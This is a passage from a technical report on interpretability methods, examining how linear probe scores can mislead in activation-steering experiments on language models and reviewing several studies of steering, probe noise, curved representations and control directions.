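where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the property, Σ is the covariance within each group and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the plain mean difference. A small λ gives a probe that avoids noisy directions. Suppose the two groups differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, with a variance of 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. With λ = 0, the probe relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, because it is less noisy. If the answer depends on the first, a push along the probe's direction has only 16% of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference.

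Sadeghi and Becker compared steering along probe directions with steering along the mean difference, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness in three real models, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For positive and negative sentiment, the two worked about equally well. These results are a serious objection to the studies by Cacioli and Yap, who both steered along directions derived from probes, but not to Walsh and Barkett, who used the mean difference. The mean difference can also fail. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports small tests of seven ways to choose a direction for correcting a model's answers, including the mean difference, and none moved the answers as intended.

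A push in the right direction may still have no visible effect if the answer is very unlikely to begin with. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push v on the probability of a concept's words into three factors:

change ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

J converts a change in the activation into changes in the logits, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation both weight each word by its current probability. If the concept's words have a combined probability P, the middle factor, the standard deviation of r, is √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 at P = 50% but only 0.03 at P = 0.1%. In text where this factor was low, steering had 95% less effect. This reduction comes from the softmax and doesn't depend on whether the model uses the direction.

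*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a clear example. A probe recovered one bit of information perfectly, but small pushes along the probe's direction had no orderly effect on how often the model answered a rival truthfully. That rate was zero without steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase. Wagers may have a similar problem if the model favours round numbers, as Claude may have done in Tabach's experiment.

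Shafran and Geva also restricted each probe to the directions in which a small push changes the output most. Probe accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. For a perturbation sweep, such a probe seems a better choice than the most accurate one, because its score is less likely to follow a quantity that the later layers do not use.

The hardest possibility to exclude is that the model holds several copies of the same information. If later layers average ten copies of a signal, pushing one has a tenth of the effect of pushing all ten equally. If they respond only to the weakest copy, raising any other copy has no effect. Cacioli acknowledges that late layers may spread magnitude over several directions, in which case a push along one would miss the others.

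Erasing a direction can show that a model uses it even when steering fails to correct the model's errors. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe identified these failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. None of 29 ways of steering corrected the failures, but erasing the direction from the activations lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference.

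Steering can therefore fail along a direction that matters. About 88% of the vector for these failures overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers, so the direction may matter without the model using the information the probe was trained to find. Liu concludes that the signal is entangled with the computation of the answer.

To explain a bend, the experimenter only needs to know how much of it depends on the quantity, and patching across doses can show this. In the example at the start of this section, patching u from one dose to another would leave the jump in place. Swapping everything except u in the layer-20 activations between doses 2 and 3 would move the jump, so the experimenter would know to look for it at layer 20 or earlier.

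## Probe scores that the perturbation itself distorts

A probe can track a quantity the model uses and still produce a misleading curve, because the perturbation changes the activations the probe reads. In steering, the clearest case, the probe score at the steered layer is a straight line in α with slope w · v, whatever the later layers do.

The small probe from the start of the report, with w = (0.5, −1), gave one activation a score of 0.8. Steering with v = (2, 0) raises the score to 1.8, 2.8 and 3.8 at strengths 1, 2 and 3. If no later layer uses the first coordinate, the model's answers don't change even though the score rises.

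For a steering vector v of given length, the probe score rises most steeply when v points along the probe's own direction, w. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of the same length typically changes the score by about 1/64 as much. Steering along w is therefore also guaranteed to raise the score more than steering in random directions does at the steered layer, so this result is no evidence about the model.

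### The line that later layers inherit

Measuring at a later layer is better but doesn't remove the problem, because the residual stream carries the vector forward. Write h₀ for the unsteered activation at the later layer and R(α) for the change in everything the layers in between have added. The steered activation is h₀ + αv + R(α), and a probe w′ at that layer returns

score(α) = score(0) + α(w′ · v) + w′ · R(α)

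The experimenter can calculate the middle term without running the model and subtract it. Here is an invented example with w′ · v = 1.5:

| Strength α | Rise in recorded score | Carried part, α(w′ · v) | Remainder, w′ · R(α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The recorded score seems to level off after strength 2, while the layers' own contribution rises and then falls. Subtracting a straight line doesn't change where the curve bends, but it can turn a levelling-off into a reversal. The subtraction has to use activations from before any normalisation, because normalisation would rescale the vector along with everything else.

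At high strengths the carried part, αv, dominates because it keeps growing while normalisation keeps R(α) bounded. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this to derive what a transformer predicts at very large α. The same growth eventually makes a probe score's curve a straight line, unless w′ and v are perpendicular.

Part of the remainder is also fixed in advance. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) shows that attention heads write a transformed copy of the steering vector into the residual stream, in a direction that doesn't depend on the prompt. An experimenter could estimate this contribution by averaging the remainder over unrelated steered prompts, then subtract it. This could also remove a real effect that all prompts share.

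The carried part may still matter for behaviour. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, added vectors to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B at one layer and removed them at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had written. In all fourteen cases they tested, the task-specific effect vanished unless they removed the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. For most of the network's depth, then, the behaviour depended on the carried vector. Subtracting the vector's contribution from a probe score helps show what the layers did in response to it, but doesn't show whether the behaviour needed it.

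### Risk and fairness in simulated economic games

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play two games from experimental economics. In the lottery, the model chose between 50 points for certain and a 50% chance of another sum. In the ultimatum game, it accepted or rejected an offered share of 100 points, and a rejection left both players with nothing.

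The researchers trained a logistic probe at layer 48 of 80 to distinguish the model's risky choices from its safe ones, then steered along the probe's direction. They measured behaviour by the switching point, the reward at which the model took the gamble half the time. By searching for suitable steering strengths, they could set this point anywhere from about 30 to 200 points, with an average error of about 2, which is good evidence that steering controls the choice.

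Fan and colleagues then plotted probe scores against the target switching point. In the lottery, the average score fell as the target rose from 40 to 240 points, as expected if a high score means a taste for risk. In the ultimatum game, the average score rose with the target. They take both results as confirmation that the direction "captures genuine preference-related variation".

However, they read the scores at layer 48, the layer they steered, and took the steering direction from the probe that produced them. If steering was on when they read the scores, the lottery curve mostly plots the steering strengths they chose, in different units. This would confirm that the program added the vector with the right sign, but not that the direction represents a preference.

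The scores come from running the model again on the prompt followed by its own answer, and the paper doesn't specify whether this second run included the steering vector. If it didn't, the scores are not circular in the same way, but the input now contains the model's choice, so a probe trained to separate risky from safe choices might be responding to the words of the answer. For a perturbation sweep, the experimenter should read the score before the model writes anything.

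The ultimatum result is harder to explain. Acceptance is the probe's positive class, so stronger steering along the probe direction should raise the score and make the model accept smaller offers. A higher acceptance threshold should therefore go with a lower score, but the paper reports the opposite. With steering on, the added vector alone would lower the score, so either the sign convention differs from the description or something else changed the scores.

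Fan and colleagues also note that risky choices had higher scores than safe ones at every target. But they trained the probe on the unsteered model's choices, which depended heavily on the sums involved. The model started taking the gamble at a reward of about 125 and accepting offers above about 30. A probe that tracked only the size of the reward would also give risky choices higher scores, because the model makes them at higher rewards. Comparing risky and safe choices at the same reward would show whether the probe measures anything more than reward size.

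The study already contains a perturbation that doesn't depend on the probe. In one version of the ultimatum game, the prompt included six worked examples. As the share of examples that accepted the offer rose from 0 to 100%, the model's own threshold fell from about 40 points to about 10. If the layer-48 score on these prompts rose as the threshold fell, the result could not come from an added vector. The word "accept" in the examples might itself affect the probe score, so it would be better to avoid this confound by taking the examples from a different kind of bargaining. This test wouldn't work for the lottery, where the same manipulation left the switching point between 97 and 101 points.

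### Doses outside the probe's training range

A probe that didn't supply the steering direction can still fail at strong doses. A plot of its probability flattens near 0 and 1 because the logistic function does, and the dose at which it flattens depends on how the probe was trained. Multiplying the weights and the offset by 4 leaves every classification unchanged but turns a probability of 73% into 98%. A weaker penalty on large weights during training can have a similar effect, so two experimenters with the same data may find plateaus that start at different doses.

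Plotting the raw score avoids this, but raw scores have no natural unit and aren't comparable between probes. One solution is to divide them by their standard deviation on the training prompts, which also makes it obvious when a dose has pushed them outside the training range.

Effective steering may be far outside that range. Shih and colleagues gave Qwen ten worked examples of putting verbs into the past tense and Llama ten of translating English into Spanish, with the answers either correct or shuffled. Their steering vector was a "function vector", the average output of a few attention heads on correct prompts. It was 77 times as long as the typical difference between correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama.

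Shih and colleagues compared the steering vector's effect with that of copying the activations from the correct prompt into every remaining layer. At full length, the vector had 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Shortened to the length of the natural difference, it had 0.7% and 1.7%. They had picked settings in which steering worked well, so the ratios may be unusual. But in these two cases, a probe trained on ordinary prompts would have had no data near the doses at which behaviour changed.

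An experimenter can test a probe at each dose on prompts where the property is known to be present or absent. At the steered layer, a test that only compares rankings is useless, because the vector adds the same amount to every score and so preserves their order. A test with a fixed cutoff can show accuracy falling even when the two groups are as far apart as before. Suppose the cutoff is zero and the scores average −1 without the property and 1 with it. A shift of 5 puts nearly all of them above the cutoff, and accuracy drops to about 50%. The ranking test becomes informative at later layers, where the prompts may respond differently to the vector. It requires running a second set of labelled prompts at every dose.

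Refitting the probe at every dose can hide how far steering has moved the model. Each new probe is fitted to the difference between the two groups at that dose, and its offset absorbs any shift they share. If steering moves every prompt towards "yes" by the same amount, the refitted scores stay flat. A curve of how far the model has moved therefore needs a single probe throughout, though refitted probes can be used to test whether a property remains readable.

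### Straight probes on curved representations

Some concepts follow a curve in activation space, and a linear probe distorts movement along it. Suppose a concept moves from one end of a half circle of radius 1 to the other, and a probe trained on the two ends measures its horizontal position. At equal steps of 30°, the scores are −1, −0.87, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.87 and 1. The concept moves at a constant speed, but an experimenter would find an S-shaped curve inside the model. On a full circle, the score would rise and then fall. The earlier argument about reversals doesn't apply, because it covers only changes of scale that preserve the order of the values.

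Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions like "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Days and months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities and compared distances between pairs of answers:

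| Concept | Correlation of output distances with distances along the activation curve | Correlation with straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

When the concept is age, straight-line distance in activation space is a poor guide to how much two output distributions differ. Layer 28 is close to the end of this 32-layer model, so some agreement between activations and outputs is unsurprising. To find the layer where a bend begins, an experimenter would also have to fit the curve at earlier layers.

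Wurgaft and colleagues then moved activations from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps. Probability passed through the neighbouring days in order along the fitted curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along a straight line. The paths along the curve also stayed 2.8 times closer, on average, to the model's normal output distributions.

A probe score could mislead in a perturbation sweep along the straight path from Tuesday to Friday. A linear probe at the steered layer would show steady movement while the answer jumps, and the experimenter would correctly conclude that later layers produce the jump. But those layers received activations from the middle of the loop, which ordinary prompts don't produce, so the jump may never occur when a prompt changes the day.

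This matters more when the push is long compared with the radius of the curve. The straight-line distance is only 1% too short for an arc half as long as the radius, but a third too short for an arc three times as long. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) varied curvature directly in artificial data. They placed two groups of points on spheres in 512 dimensions, with radii from 100 down to 0.5, and moved points from one group towards the other at strengths of up to 20. Their method follows a curved path, which it finds by applying principal component analysis to polynomial combinations of the coordinates. On the most strongly curved spheres, with radii below about 1, points moved by this method strayed about a third as far from the data as points moved in a straight line. The difference is partly due to scale, because a push of 20 in any straight direction goes far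 beyond a sphere of radius 0.5.

Raval and colleagues also looked for curvature in real activations from four concept datasets. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations and reconstruct them, and computed the ratio of the shortest path between two activations to the straight-line distance. The ratio was often well above 1 and differed between concepts. But they define the path length in units of the original activations and the straight-line distance in units of the compressed space, so an autoencoder that doubled all distances when decompressing would give a ratio of 2 without any curvature. The experiments on days and ages are better evidence because they compare the curves with the model's outputs.

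When a model represents a concept along a curve, the experimenter can record the position of the nearest point on the fitted curve instead of a probe score. This requires a concept with several ordered values, because two values such as "yes" and "no" don't define a curve. The position is meaningless far from the curve (at the centre of a circle, all points are equally near), so the experimenter should also record the distance from the curve.

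### Noise that looks like a second mediator

A probe score varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as the subject of the text or errors in the probe's weights, and this variation has the same effects as noise. It isn't measurement noise in the ordinary sense, because without random damage a network gives the same activations every time it processes the same prompt.

Suppose the dose d sets the average of the true quantity z, individual prompts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1, and the logit difference m equals z. The probe score x is z plus unrelated variation, also with a standard deviation of 1. Among prompts at the same dose, half of the variance in x is noise, so a prompt whose score is 1 above the average has a z only 0.5 above it on average. The best linear prediction of m from both variables is

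m = 0.5x + 0.5d

The dose acts entirely through z, yet the formula attributes half of its effect to a direct route. An experimenter could easily mistake this for evidence of a second mediator. In general, the share of the effect that appears direct equals the share of the score variance at a fixed dose that is due to noise.

Noise in the probe score can also split a state-trace plot, which compares behaviour at equal values of the internal quantity. Suppose steering raises the average z to 2, while a few examples in the prompt leave it at 0. Among prompts with a probe score of 1, the average z is 1.5 under steering and 0.5 with the examples, so the points fall on two curves even though z alone determines the behaviour.

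A sharp threshold inside the model also looks like a gradual slope when plotted against the probe score. If the model answers "yes" whenever z is above 0, and the average z is 0, the share of "yes" answers is 24% at a score of −1, 50% at 0, 76% at 1 and 92% at 2.

Averaging over prompts at each dose reduces the noise. With 100 prompts, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to 0.1. But averages hide jumps on individual prompts, and they don't help if the perturbation changes the error itself, for instance by making every answer longer. A second remedy is to train two probes on separate data and use one to correct the other. With scores x₁ and x₂ at a fixed dose,

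corrected slope = cov(m, x₂) / cov(x₁, x₂)

In the example, both covariances are 1, so the corrected slope is 1, the true value, instead of 0.5. The correction removes only errors that the two probes don't share. It also leaves each probe with half the training data, which makes both noisier.

The choice of direction also affects how noisy the probe score is. Sadeghi and Becker measured how often a random example with a property scored higher than one without it. This happened 96% to 98% of the time with the best probe directions, but only 60% to 89% of the time with the mean difference. Reusing a mean-difference steering vector as a probe therefore makes the score noisier as well as circular.

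### Random directions and a second measurement

Any strong push may change the score, so researchers usually test whether a steering effect depends on direction by also steering with random vectors of equal length. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering the open model OLMo along a probe for social events raised the share of such events in its stories by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24. A random direction also lowered it, so part of the fall may come from general disruption. The rise is more convincing because disruption would have lowered the share. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a steering method that improved its reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size.

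A random direction alone can be too weak a control. Shih and colleagues compared several vectors of equal length, again as a share of the reference effect:

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Natural change on the same prompt | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average natural change on other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
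| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the intended vector worked. In Qwen, the intended vector beat the random direction, but a vector for an unrelated task did at least as well. If the random direction had been the only control, the intended vector would have looked task-specific in both models.

Sadeghi and Becker matched directions by their side effect on unrelated text instead of by length. Steering three models towards "unknown" raised the share of questions they declined to answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction. These were questions on which the models' wrong answers had varied between attempts. Matching by side effect is fairer than matching by length if some directions are more disruptive than others. However, it requires a separate sweep of strengths for every direction, and equal disruption of unrelated text doesn't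 guarantee equal disruption of the task.

For the probe score, a better control is a random vector with the same length as v and the same overlap w · v. It produces exactly the same line at the steered layer, so if the answers change differently under the two vectors, the score at that layer cannot explain the behaviour by itself. When v points exactly along w, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment, no other vector has the same length and overlap, which is a good reason not to steer with the direction that the probe reads.

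The experimenter can also record a second quantity that would fail for different reasons than the probe score. The logit lens is less independent of the probe than it seems because, apart from normalisation, its difference between "yes" and "no" is also a projection onto a fixed direction, and so includes the steering vector's component along that direction. An attention score, or the effect of a patch on the next step of a task, would be more independent.

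Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. When they changed the internal value of one state without changing the text, the model applied the next move to the changed value in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another. Equally complex edits in random directions had this effect in about 2% of cases.

Under the first set of rules, function-vector steering achieved 64%, not far behind the direct edit. But the added vector was about 2.2 times as long as the edit and had a median cosine of only 0.25 with it, so its component along the edit was roughly half as long as the edit. A probe along that direction would have shown about half of the full change in state at the steered layer, even though the model usually behaved as if the state had changed completely. Later layers may have converted the rest of the vector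 into the same state, or the vector may have affected the answer by another route. The experimenter couldn't distinguish these explanations from the probe score and the behaviour alone, and would still have to follow the vector through the layers between the steered layer and the output.
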